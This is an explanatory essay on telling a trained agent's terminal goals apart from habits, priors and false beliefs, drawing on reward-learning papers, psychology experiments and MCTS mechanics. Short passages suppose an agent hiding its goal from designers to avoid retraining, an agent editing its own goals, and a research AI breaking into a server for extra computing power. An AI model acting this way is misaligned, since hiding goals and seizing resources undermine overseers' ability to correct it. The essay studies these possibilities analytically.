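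The paper represents Alice's terminal goals by a reward r(s) for each situation s. Her instrumental goals appear in a value V*(s), which measures how much reward above the long-run average an agent can expect from s onwards if it acts optimally. A learned reward r̂ *conflates* the two if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change which behaviour is best, so c and k are there only to ignore such differences. β is the degree of conflation. Near 0, the learned reward is almost correct, and at 1 it treats value as if it were reward.

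Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states to show how much damage a small β can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1. From there, it can either stay for any number of steps or move to a terminal state, which gives a large reward M and leads back to the common state.

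The best policy is always to move on. An extended version of the paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives this policy's average reward as ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.97 per step when ε is 0.01 and M is 100. Relative to the common state, the terminal state has a value of about 99.0 and the instrumental state about 97.1. The instrumental state's value is nearly as high because an agent there is one step away from the reward of 100.

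When β is 0.03, the learned reward for the instrumental state is about 1.94, although its true reward is −1. By the learned reward, an agent that stays there collects 1.94 per step, while one that keeps moving collects only about 1.00 because it has to spend so long in the common state. The better planner therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any β above roughly 0.0203 produces this result. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that any fixed degree of conflation does so once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

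A common method for learning rewards, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, is prone to this mistake. People compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the method assumes that they choose by adding up the rewards within each clip. But people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. Someone comparing clips of chess may prefer the one where a player captures the opponent's queen, because the capture makes winning more likely. The method has no term for what happens after the clip, so the learned reward is attached to the capture itself.

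Marklund and colleagues prove that this can make the learned reward completely wrong. Suppose each clip shows a single step, both clips in a pair start from the same state, and unlimited comparisons link all the states. If people choose by adding the value of the last state to the rewards before it, the method learns V* plus a constant, so β is 1. With longer clips, it learns some mixture of reward and value.

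Another example involving a key comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key it needs to complete the level. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned from people, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues point out that the learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, which suggests conflation. However, this is their interpretation of a video, and they didn't run an experiment to rule out other explanations. They also acknowledge that their definition is probably too strict for realistic settings, and that their result about small β covers only the three-state environment.

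### What would tell ends from means

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, had already proposed learning the reward and the value together as a remedy. Their model scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the judging person's estimate of what will follow. This is the plan-until-habit formula without the discounting, applied to human judgments of clips.

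The person's estimate can be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right. This person will prefer clips in which the robot moves left. A method that assumes the person understands the grid will infer that they value being on the left. The bootstrapped model can attribute the preference to the person's value estimate and still recover the right reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works whether or not the person's beliefs are correct, provided their choices fit the model and they expect the effects of any one clip to wear off eventually.

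They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people, who both wanted the robot in the top right corner but disagreed about whether it could pass through the walls. The method recovered the same reward from both. When the two clips in each pair ended in different places, it took around 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so these results don't show how well the method would work with real people.

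Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state. The person's estimate of the future is then the same for both, so only the rewards along the way can affect the choice. Marklund and Van Roy also rely on clips that show both actions and outcomes. Someone who sees only the actions has less evidence, because the person acting may be mistaken about where those actions lead.

The same comparison can be made for the agent that collects keys. Imagine two equally long routes to a gate that confiscates every key, with a useless key lying on only one of them. Either way, the agent ends up in the same place with nothing in its inventory. If it simulates past the gate, a cached value for carrying keys gives it no reason to prefer either route. A standard that awards 0.8 for each key it picks up does. (An action habit could still pull the agent towards the visible key, so the experimenter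 would also have to make the planner choose every move.)

### Money, and the sailor who misses the sea

John Stuart Mill described how a means can become an end in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles and is worth only what it can buy, yet people come to want it for itself. The desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires it could satisfy fade. Mill explained this by association, since people so regularly get money before they get the things they want.

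Mill thought that happiness is the only thing people ultimately desire, so he had to say that money becomes part of a miser's happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called this a contradiction, because if people desire money for itself, then pleasure isn't the only thing they desire. Whether money is a terminal goal for the miser depends on whether he scores his plans by it. If he would stop hoarding once it no longer pleased him, money is still an instrumental goal, and pleasure is the terminal one. If he would rather be rich and miserable, money is a terminal goal.

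Mill treated habit separately. He wrote that people may keep doing something from habit after they have stopped desiring it, sometimes without noticing and sometimes against their considered preference. The miser is different, because having money makes him happy and failing to get it makes him unhappy. Mill thus had both explanations of the surplus keys, but the only test he offered for deciding between them was careful observation of oneself and others.

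The psychologist Gordon Allport generalized from such cases in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), arguing that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea years later, when he is a wealthy banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work loses him money.

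The banker's longing for the sea is hard to explain as an action habit, because nothing in his office would trigger it. Behaviourists answered that the trigger could be incidental. For example, an angler who has always fished in fine June weather may feel like fishing when he sees the barometer in his city home. Allport replied that this would leave people's interests largely to chance. He also complained that a related theory didn't explain how a motive, once aroused, gets past obstacles, which is much the same problem as Romeo's wall. But his examples are mostly anecdotes, and he doesn't report whether the banker would go to any trouble to get back to sea, or whether a lake would do.

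William McDougall, another psychologist, had objected to an earlier version of the theory. He argued that if a means can turn into a motive through use, walking and getting dressed should by now be overwhelming passions. Allport answered that a skill drives people only while they are still mastering it, which is why toddlers walk for the sake of walking and adults walk to get somewhere. He thought interests such as art and science last because nobody ever finishes mastering them.

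Some of Allport's evidence from animals fits habit better than a new goal. He cites rats that learned a task while hungry and often still performed it when full. He also cites rats that kept using a long, difficult path to a goal for a time after learning a short, easy one. Those rats didn't take a better route to the same place, which is the opposite of what Romeo does.

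## Whether the two predictions really diverge

As an agent gets better at planning, a habit of collecting useless keys should fade, while a terminal goal should persist and lead the agent to new ways of getting them. Working backwards from what the agent does to why it does it takes four premises:

1. Better planning takes control away from habit.
2. A terminal goal stays fixed as planning improves.
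3. Raising an agent's capability changes its planning and nothing else.
4. Only a terminal goal makes an agent both keep pursuing useless means and find new ways to get them.

None of these holds in general, but an experimenter can sometimes make them hold. The ways they fail show what an experiment has to rule out.

### An agent that can plan may still not do so

Improving an agent's planner doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. People seem to plan mainly when planning earns them more reward. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool et al., 2018) reviews evidence for this from a two-step game, the forerunner of the three-stage game that Keramati and colleagues used. In the original version, planning earned simulated players no more than relying on cached values did, so in 2016 Kool's group built a version in which planning earns more.

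Each round of the new version starts in one of two situations, and both offer the same two destinations. A planner who finds a high payoff at one destination knows to head there from either start, whereas a cached value applies only to the start where the player learned it. Among 184 people who played this version, those who planned more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.55. Among 197 who played the original, the correlation was only 0.10 and not significant.

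In 2017 Kool et al. told players at the start of each round whether it would pay five times the usual amount. Players planned more for high stakes in the new version of the task, but not in the original, where planning earns nothing extra. Kool et al. conclude that people weigh what they gain from planning against the effort it takes. The theory of Daw and colleagues, in which people act on the more reliable estimate, doesn't predict this, because multiplying the payoffs makes neither estimate more accurate.

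A key collector that divides control in this way might keep making cheap detours even after its planner improves.

Habit and planning may also work together instead of competing. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, describe a hierarchy in which a planner chooses between single actions and whole habitual sequences. They predict that each action in a habitual sequence will lead straight to the next. For a key collector, such a sequence might run from seeing a key to picking it up. The planner would decide whether to start the sequence but wouldn't check each step. A planner that looks further ahead might use such sequences more, since they let it plan more steps with fewer decisions.

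### Five places where training can leave its mark

Even when the agent uses its planner, the effect of better planning depends on what training changed. Training may have left the agent with an action habit, a cached value used where the search stops, an action prior, a false belief that keys will be useful, or a standard that counts keys as good.

"Better planning" can mean a deeper search, a broader search that considers more options at each step, or a better *world model*, meaning more accurate predictions of what the agent's actions lead to.

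A deeper search reduces the influence of a cached value, as the plan-until-habit formula showed, but improving the planner does not affect an action habit that bypasses it.

When an agent has a false belief, a deeper search can make it pursue useless means more often. Suppose the agent wrongly expects that a key will open a chest worth 1 in ten steps. It has no cached value for carrying keys, its discount factor is 0.9, and the detour to the key again has a penalty of 0.2. If it simulates five steps, it foresees only the penalty and leaves the key. If it simulates ten, it also foresees the chest's reward, worth about 0.35 after discounting, and fetches the key. An observer would see the agent collect more useless keys the further it plans, as if keys were a terminal goal.

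Programs that plan in a learned world model could easily make this mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the search used by one such program, the game-playing MuZero. If a program learns its model only in mazes where chests outnumber keys, the model may keep predicting chests that aren't there.

### Options that the search never tries

A planner usually can't examine every possible future, so it needs a way to choose which to examine. MuZero and its predecessor AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, use Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, the program follows a path of imagined moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, estimates that position's value with a neural network, and passes the estimate back along the path. The network's estimate is a cached value used where the search stops.

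The network also supplies an action prior, which helps decide which moves the simulations follow. At each position, the search takes the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n)

Q(a) is the average value the search has found for action a so far. P(a) is the action prior, the probability the network gives action a before any search. N counts the simulations that have passed through this position, and n counts those that took action a. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. The prior steers the search towards actions to which the network gives a high probability, while dividing by 1 + n steers it away from actions it has already tried often. When the search ends, the program plays the action with the most visits, as *AlphaViT* (2024) explains.

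Suppose the key collector has two options, fetching a useless key and skipping it. By its own standard fetching is worth 0.5 and skipping is worth 0.7, so it should skip. But the agent fetched nearly every key in training, and its network now gives skipping a very low prior. Let c be 1, and let Q start at 0 for an action the search hasn't tried, as it does in the description of AlphaZero in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026). If a single simulation is enough to reveal each option's true value, the search has to run this long:

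| Prior on skipping the key | Simulations before the search first tries skipping | Simulations before skipping has the most visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41 | 83 |
| 0.01 | about 2,700 | about 5,400 |
| 0.001 | about 252,000 | about 504,000 |
| 0 | never | never |

When the prior is small, dividing it by ten makes the search about a hundred times longer, because the score depends on the square root of N.

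With a prior of exactly 0, the exploration term is 0 no matter how long the search runs. The score for skipping stays at its starting value of 0, while fetching always scores at least 0.5, so the search never tries skipping, even though it is worth 0.7. The search would try skipping if every other option scored below 0, which can happen in a losing position if the program counts a loss as −1. A network rarely outputs an exact zero, but a prior of 0.001 has the same effect on any agent that runs only a few thousand simulations per move.

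AlphaZero has some protection against this. Its c grows slowly as the search gets longer, so it would need fewer simulations than the table shows. It also adds random noise to the priors, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains, but only for the next move. For an option five moves ahead, no noise is added until the agent reaches that point.

Once the search has tried an action many times, the prior matters much less. *Chess AI* (2021) notes that the search then relies increasingly on the values it has found. But in one example from *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, the search keeps giving an inferior action a share of the simulations proportional to 1/√N. This wastes some computation but doesn't change the move if the program plays the most-visited action.

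Action priors can affect planning even more when there are too many possible actions to list. *A0C* (2018) adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, such as turning a joint by any angle. Its network generates the actions that enter the search tree, so an action it never generates can't get a score.

Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, combine habit and planning differently. In their model, a habit is a probability distribution over an agent's intentions before it takes any goal into account. To pursue a goal, the agent looks for an intention that keeps the sum of two quantities small: the gap between the future it predicts and the one it is aiming for, and the distance between its new intentions and its habitual ones. Departing from habit increases the second quantity, and looking further ahead doesn't by itself reduce that increase, so a small saving of effort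 might not be enough to make such an agent skip a key.

The next table shows how each improvement in planning affects useless detours, assuming that the agent's weights stay fixed.

| What training left behind | Deeper search | Broader search | Better world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action habit | No effect unless the planner also gains control of the move | No effect unless the planner also gains control of the move | No effect unless the planner also gains control of the move |
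| Cached value at the edge of the search | Fewer detours, and none once the search reaches the end of the episode | Little effect, and it may reveal new ways to get keys | Makes a deep search more accurate but doesn't correct the cached value |
| Action prior | Little effect if the search never tries skipping | Fewer detours once the search tries skipping often enough | Little effect until the search tries skipping |
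| False belief that keys will be useful | May cause more detours | May reveal new ways to get keys | Ends the detours once the agent predicts that the keys will stay unused |
| Standard that counts keys as good | Detours continue, and the agent may find keys further away | Detours continue, and the agent may find new routes | Detours continue, with fewer failed attempts |

Of the first four causes, only the cached value reliably fades as the search gets deeper. An experimenter who looked only at search depth could easily mistake a false belief for a terminal goal. An action prior would look just as persistent until the experimenter broadened the search.

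### Terminal goals that are hard to see

An agent can also keep a terminal goal while acting on it less. A good planner will leave a key if fetching it means missing something better, as in the earlier example of the missed chest. The useless detours may then disappear as planning gets deeper, which is what the habit reading predicts. A wall cutter could make them disappear too, by letting the agent reach chests it couldn't reach before.

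The agent may also stop collecting keys because it has enough of them. Its standard might assign 0.8 to each key up to the fifth and nothing to any after that. A good planner would gather five keys quickly, then ignore the rest. An experimenter who watched only the second half of the episode would see no sign that it valued keys. A poor planner with the same standard might still be looking for its fifth key when the episode ended, so it would seem to value keys more.

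An agent could change its terminal goals by reflecting on them, but planning alone gives it little reason to. If an agent that values keys considers a plan in which it stops valuing them, it judges the plan by its current goals, and the plan scores badly because it leads to fewer keys. Conflicting goals give it more reason to change. For example, an agent might value keys in rooms with red walls and chests in rooms with blue walls. While it is in a blue room and values chests, a good planner can foresee that it will waste time on keys in the next red room, so it has a reason to prevent this, perhaps by locking the red door. If it could also edit its own goals, it might remove one of the two. Its remaining goal would then be poor evidence of the goals it originally learned in training.

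A capable agent might also hide its goal. If it knows that its designers will retrain it when they see it hoarding keys, it has a reason to leave the keys alone while they are watching. Hiding the goal requires the agent to know a lot about its designers and to care about keys beyond the current episode, so this explanation is far-fetched for Langosco and colleagues' network, which had no memory of earlier screens. Better planning could make the useless detours disappear in an agent that meets these conditions, because keys are its terminal goal.

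### Planning can create new habits

Larger models and models that developers train to reason or use tools have different weights from their predecessors, so their goals may differ. Suppose developers teach the key collector to use a route finder, and most of the practice routes end at a key. The agent gets better at finding its way, but it may also come to value keys more. If it then collects more useless keys, better planning may not be the reason.

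Planning can also change habits. Kool et al. describe Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, in which an agent uses its world model to simulate experiences and updates its cached values as though those experiences were real. It can do this while idle and then act quickly from the updated values.

In a 2014 experiment that Kool et al. summarise, Gershman, Markman and Otto tested whether people do something similar. Participants first learned that in situation 1 of a small game, action A led to situation 2 and action B led to situation 3. They then learned that A was the better choice in situation 1. Next, they played situations 2 and 3 separately and found that situation 3 paid more. Finally, they returned to situation 1, and the researchers told them that only their first choice would now earn money.

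People shifted towards B, which neither standard account predicts. Cached values for situation 1 can't change, because the participants never went from there to the new payoffs. A planner should ignore those payoffs, because they no longer count. Gershman and colleagues propose that the participants had simulated the missing connection and updated their cached values. A demanding second task reduced the shift when people did it while learning the new payoffs, but had no effect during the final choices. A short rest before the final choices increased the shift.

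A habit can therefore reflect earlier planning. If the key collector works out that surplus keys are useless and stores the result, it will leave them alone even when it later has no time to plan. Contrary to the earlier prediction, its detours would then not return when planning depth goes back down, even though a habit caused them. Conversely, an agent with a terminal goal for keys might practise fetching them until it no longer needed to plan, so that its behaviour at shallow depths looked like just a habit.

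AlphaZero does something like this throughout training. It uses search to find better moves and values, then trains its network towards them. If it trained in mazes where every key opens a chest, deeper search could strengthen its prior for fetching keys.

Freezing the weights rules out both kinds of change inside the network. If the agent can keep notes from one maze to the next, the experimenter also has to clear them, because stored notes can work like a cache.

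### Goals that an agent chooses from habit

There is a harder problem with the premise that only a terminal goal produces both persistence and new means. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2022) repeat an example of a professor who walks to the doorway he has used for years, although he knows that it recently closed for renovations. When he notices his mistake, he turns towards another entrance. He shows both persistence and new means, but nobody would conclude that he values the doorway for its own sake. He walked to it out of habit, then changed course because he wanted to get into his office.

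A useless key leads to nothing that corresponds to the office. A simple mixture of habit and planning may explain why the agent walks up to a blocked corridor, but not why it then looks for another way to reach the key. That search requires the planner to be aiming at the key, though the agent may have chosen the key as its goal out of habit.

Cushman and Morris (2015) proposed in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* that people often choose goals by habit. Kool et al. explain that this would be efficient because everyday life offers far too many possible goals to evaluate each one by planning. It is quicker to remember which goals have been rewarding in similar situations, and to plan only how to reach the one selected. They give the example of a journalist for whom "obtain interviews" is a good goal almost every day. She can adopt it from habit, but she'll need quite different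 plans to interview a president and a dissident.

Cushman and Morris tested this with a modified two-step game. Participants chose between two of four numbered actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue situation, and the other two usually led to a red one. All four had the same small chance of leading to a green situation instead.

Suppose someone chooses action 1, which usually leads to blue, but lands in green and gets a reward. A planner should learn nothing from this about whether to aim for blue, because green is equally likely whatever the person chooses. A cached value for action 1 might rise, but that wouldn't make action 3 more attractive. Yet after such rewards, participants became more likely to choose action 3, which also usually leads to blue. They seem to have credited the reward to the goal they had been aiming for. Kool et al. report that this effect appeared in several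 experiments.

This is strong evidence that people can store value for a goal as well as for an action. But the participants chose among a few coloured situations in a laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show how often habit selects people's goals elsewhere, or whether trained programs do the same.

A key collector built like this would first choose a goal g by its cached value V(s, g) in situation s, and then look for the plan most likely to reach g. Better planning would improve only the second step. If "get the key" had the highest cached value, the agent would find shorter routes to useless keys, go around walls and use the key-making bench. It would behave like an agent with a terminal goal in all four mazes of the two-by-two design. Even searching to the end of the episode wouldn't stop it from pursuing useless keys, because the planner checks only whether a plan reaches the key.

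While such an agent is pursuing a key, its planner treats the key as good in itself. But the planner has that target because of V(s, g), an estimate of how rewarding the goal will be, which may be wrong. If the agent could use its planner to compare goals by what they lead to, it would drop the useless key. An agent with keys as a terminal goal would make the same comparison and still count the key in favour of the plan.

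The agent's preparations offer one way to tell whether keys are a terminal goal or whether it adopts the goal of getting a key only when it sees one. Suppose the agent is in a room with a wall cutter and no keys in sight, and knows that the next room has useless keys behind a wall. It has a reason to take the cutter along if keys are a terminal goal, but not yet if it must first see a key. This test fails if something broader triggers the goal, such as being in a maze, because the agent would then already have the goal in the first room.

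Further experience might also help distinguish a habit from a terminal goal. Suppose the agent starts with a cached value of 0.8 for the goal and a learning rate of 0.5, and each trip to a key brings no reward. The cached value falls to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, so after three trips it is below the penalty of 0.2 and the agent stops going. But this test requires letting the agent learn, which might also change a terminal goal. Preparation is the cleaner test because the weights can stay fixed.

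### Sticking with a goal after choosing it

People can also become attached to a goal simply by choosing it. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), describe an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some saw the costs before choosing and others only afterwards. Those who saw them afterwards, adults and children alike, tended to stick with the goal they had chosen. They hadn't yet invested anything in it, so the usual explanation, that people hate to waste what they have already spent, doesn't apply.

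The attachment is to the goal rather than a particular way of reaching it. In one of Holton and colleagues' examples, someone has decided to make lasagne, but the usual shop has run out of pasta sheets. They may drive all the way to another shop instead of considering a different recipe. A key collector that behaved like this would find new routes to a key it had set out for, even after the last chest disappeared.

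Holton and colleagues suggest two mechanisms that could produce this. Choosing a goal may filter out alternatives, so that people overlook them or stop considering them. It may also add a bonus to anything that brings the goal closer. The filter works much like an action prior, and a broader search could weaken it. The bonus changes how the agent scores plans, so it is hard to distinguish from a terminal goal while it lasts.

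It may not last long. Holton and colleagues mention a child who spends half an hour building a tower of blocks and happily knocks it over once it is finished. The child cared a great deal about completing the tower, but not about having one.

An experimenter can separate commitment from a lasting terminal goal by changing when the agent learns that a key is useless. If the agent sets out only for keys it believed were useful when it chose them, commitment is a good explanation. If it sets out for keys it already knew were useless, something other than commitment made it choose them.

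Some evidence also suggests that people's commitment to a goal is weakest when the goal itself loses value. In a 2024 study by Holton and others, participants pursued one goal while its value and the values of the alternatives changed. They increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives but still noticed when their own goal lost value. If the key collector is committed in the same way, it should respond fairly well to news that the key it is chasing has become useless.

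Finally, fetching a key that opens nothing may still be useful practice. Holton and colleagues suggest that arbitrary goals in play can help children explore or practise skills. An agent that expects harder mazes later might fetch spare keys for the same reason, and fetching them would then be an instrumental goal.

### Whether capable planning overrides everything else

According to the objections so far, a capable agent could plan well while old habits and priors still influence what it does. Some people doubt that this mixture would last. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished written dialogue, Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss an AI that can complete a six-month machine-learning research project. Both accept that it would need to set objectives, make plans and revise them, but they disagree about whether it would also use those abilities in ways unusual for research,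 such as breaking into a server to get more computing power.

Gillen thinks an AI that can do novel research would probably also be able to find extra computing power, unless something specifically stops it. Research keeps producing new obstacles, so a good researcher must have learned general ways to notice what is missing and get it. He expects a novel project to contain more than ten steps that differ from the training data more than finding extra computing power does.

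MacDermott replies that an AI could know how to break into the server without ever using that knowledge when it plans. It might search ahead when it plays chess but only repeat old jokes when it tries to be funny. He also doubts that greater capability has to come from more planning. A chess program with excellent learned value estimates plays better than one with crude estimates, even if both search the same way. On this view, capability often grows because the system has stored more useful results from past computation, so the first premise is doubtful.

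Gillen answers that stored results help least when an obstacle is completely new. He would judge whether a system can really plan by whether it overcomes many different obstacles that it never met in training. This test resembles the one with the key-making bench, and neither shows what the agent is planning for.

MacDermott then offers three thought experiments. In one, developers train a model to answer "blah" whenever "blah" appears in the prompt. He is more than 80% confident that the model would learn a simple rule instead of planning how to say "blah". Gillen first suggests other possibilities, such as the model seeing beauty in the word or acting from something like a compulsion, but eventually accepts that a simple rule is likely for a single short word.

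In the next example, developers train a model never to use the letter "g" in its reasoning while it learns to solve hard problems. MacDermott expects the model to find ways around the restriction but also to become less likely to use methods with names like "graph aggregation". It would think of those methods less often, like the options with a low action prior, without disliking them. Gillen agrees that this could happen when a problem has many solutions. But if only one method works, he expects the model to find it, because training would penalise failure.

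The last case most resembles the surplus keys. Developers reward a model for doing research in the style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. MacDermott expects this to change which strategies the model considers, but not what it is trying to achieve. Gillen thinks it could equally change the model's preferences, habits or many other things, and points out that these changes would generalize differently. If the style comes from the strategies the model considers, it might notice after six months that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, and deliberately practise having them. If the style has become a goal, the model might keep it even after discovering that it makes the research worse.

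Gillen's argument is most convincing when a habit causes failures that the agent can notice. A researcher who keeps missing good ideas has a reason to ask why, but a key collector that opens every chest a few steps late may never have one, because its detours don't cause any failure it would notice. Better planning may therefore remove harmful habits long before it removes those that only waste a few steps.

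The dialogue barely covers reflection. In a later exchange, a reader suggests that developers could stop a model from re-examining its highest-level aims while letting it reconsider everything else. Gillen doubts that this would hold up in a model that was a very capable researcher, because the block would have to survive months of work on a problem that it made harder to solve. Neither side offers an experiment, so the dialogue is most useful for the contrast between a limited set of strategies and a changed goal.

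### When the predictions do diverge

Suppose an experimenter keeps the agent's weights fixed, clears its notes and lets the planner control every move. The planner has an exact copy of the rules and examines every option to the end of the episode. It compares whole plans by the agent's own standard, rather than looking for the best route to a goal the agent has already adopted. The detour to a useless key carries its usual penalty of 0.2 and has no other effects.

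If keys aren't a terminal goal, the agent now skips the detour. Its move can't come from an action habit, its score includes no cached value, a low prior can't keep it from considering skipping, and it has no false belief about what the key will open. If the agent's standard assigns the key a value of 0.8, it takes the detour. When the usual route is blocked, it uses any other route that lowers its score by less than 0.8.

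The agent must also have no overriding reason to skip the key. Even if keys are a terminal goal, it might skip one because the detour would mean giving up something it values more, because it already has as many keys as it wants, or because it has a reason to hide what it wants.

These conditions are realistic for a small maze. A planner needs to evaluate each situation only once for each number of steps left, even though many paths may lead to it. This matters because an agent with four possible moves has about 10^36 paths of 60 steps, too many to examine separately. In the 13-by-13 test mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a situation is defined by the agent's position and which of the 10 keys and 3 chests remain. That gives at most 169 × 2^13, or about 1.4 million, situations, which an ordinary computer can handle.

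The agent's own standard is harder to find. The experimenter can't substitute the designers' reward, because a useless key is worth nothing under that reward and the planner would skip it whatever the agent valued. A trained network may not contain a separate standard that a planner can use. If it doesn't, the experimenter has to deepen and broaden the search in the network's own planning, while checking what the network predicts the keys will do.

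## People and game-playing programs given more time to plan

Some researchers have given people and programs different amounts of time to plan and examined how this affected something they had learned earlier. Others have compared strong planners with weak ones. None of these studies tests for a terminal goal, but they show which learned errors go away when planning improves.

### A habit that shows for a fraction of a second

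Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to give people the kind of habit that well-trained rats have. After days of practice at pressing certain buttons, people usually adapt easily when the rules change. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, suspected that people had formed habits that these tests didn't reveal. They proposed that a familiar cue makes a person prepare the practised response, but that the person often has time to replace it before moving.

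Researchers taught 22 people to press a particular key for each of four unfamiliar symbols. After 4,000 practice trials over four days, the researchers swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, participants took an average of 44 trials to learn the new rule, compared with 40 for a set of symbols they had barely practised, and the difference was not significant. Judging by this measure alone, four days of practice had not formed a habit.

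The researchers then controlled how much time people had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment in the 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, people could only guess. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly pressed the correct one.

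Practice had a large but brief effect. In the first 300 milliseconds when an accurate response was possible, people pressed the old key 25 percentage points more often after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference was 7 points.

Short and long preparation times came in random order, so the same person might press the old key on one trial and the correct key on the next. Extra time hadn't erased the habit, which is probably an action habit. It seems to have helped by letting the person's deliberate choice control the movement. Looking further ahead would have made no difference, since the task only required people to remember a new rule.

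Even with 900 to 1,200 milliseconds to prepare, people made more of the old responses after four days of practice than after minimal practice (P = 0.01). *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the result when it describes the effect of practice as disappearing with longer preparation.

Hardwick and colleagues explain their results as a race between two responses. Suppose the old response is ready 400 milliseconds after the symbol appears, and the correct one after 550. A person who has to move at 450 milliseconds presses the old key, but would press the correct one if allowed to wait until 600. In the experiment, accurate responses to the swapped symbols came about 155 milliseconds later than accurate responses to the unchanged ones.

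Another 14 people practised for 20 days, completing 20,000 trials. Under severe time pressure, they pressed the old key 10 percentage points more often than the four-day group. The researchers think extra practice made the old response ready sooner, without making it harder to override, and so lengthened the period in which people could press the old key before the new response was ready. But the delay for the swapped symbols was 156 milliseconds, almost exactly the same as after four days, so that period may not have grown much.

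The 20-day group also pressed the old keys more often when they had no time limit. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that these people kept responding at the speed that had worked during practice. They had time to correct themselves but didn't use it, just as an agent may have a good planner but not use it.

### The same time pressure when an outcome becomes worthless

Both keys in that experiment were equally easy to press, and no outcome lost its value. An agent that fetches useless keys is more like a person who keeps working for something worthless than like the participants in that experiment. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations after identical training.

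Participants played a character called Sam, who enjoys meeting people and being in nature. Four coloured buildings represented organisations that each offered Sam one of these pleasures. Participants learned whether to contact each organisation by phone or by bicycle. They lost 5 points for any response and earned 20 for a correct one. Everyone completed 1,440 training trials over six sessions.

The researchers then told 29 participants that Sam was now bored with one of the two pleasures. To avoid losing points, these participants had to stop contacting the two organisations that offered it. Another 28 participants learned instead that two organisations now wanted Sam to contact them the other way. Both groups had to respond when a tone sounded, with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare.

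Rafei and colleagues scored how well people adjusted. A score of 0 means they adjusted perfectly, and a score of 1 means they treated the changed and unchanged organisations alike.

| Time to prepare | Score after the method of contact changed | Score after an outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 seconds | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.5–0.8 seconds | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8–1.1 seconds | 0.11 | 0.34 |
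| 1.1–1.4 seconds | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Extra time removed most of the errors after the method of contact changed, but very few after an outcome lost its value. The small drop between the first and third rows of the right-hand column was not significant (P = 0.077).

A simple count of responses to the worthless outcome is harder to interpret, because it rose slightly with more time. Most of that increase came from two participants who seem to have done the opposite of what they were told. People also tended to respond less when they had little time, even to organisations that still offered something valuable. The score adjusts for this by comparing responses to the two kinds of organisation.

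Rafei and colleagues think many of the remaining errors came from false beliefs. On a test of which organisation offered which pleasure, participants scored 93% in the first session but 79% in the last. The researchers corrected the participants' mistakes before the final test, but suspect their knowledge remained weak. With the two unusual participants excluded, those who had known less were significantly worse at telling worthless outcomes from valuable ones.

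If someone wrongly believes that the yellow building still offers something Sam enjoys, contacting it is sensible, and another half a second to think won't correct that belief. The agent whose world model predicts a chest that isn't there has much the same problem.

The experiment also used different people for the two tests and had no group with only minimal practice, so some of the errors under time pressure may have nothing to do with training. Rafei and colleagues didn't check whether people had really stopped wanting the worthless outcome. A participant who still liked looking at pictures of landscapes, whatever Sam felt about them, might have kept responding for that reason. The test can't distinguish this person from one who has a habit or a false belief.

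### Whether strong planners form weaker habits

Some people plan more than others even when they have the same amount of time. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) investigated whether people who plan more are better at giving up an action once its outcome becomes worthless.

The game was similar to the three-stage game that Keramati and colleagues used to study time pressure, but simpler. In both games, what players choose after a reward shows whether they are planning or just repeating the choices that came before it.

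In the first experiment, 90 participants played one version of the game for gold coins and another for silver coins. Each coin was worth 25 cents, and each choice cost 1 cent. After 200 rounds, they learned from a message that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour would earn them nothing. They then had ten more chances to play for each colour, without seeing the results. Anyone who kept playing for the worthless coins lost a cent with each choice.

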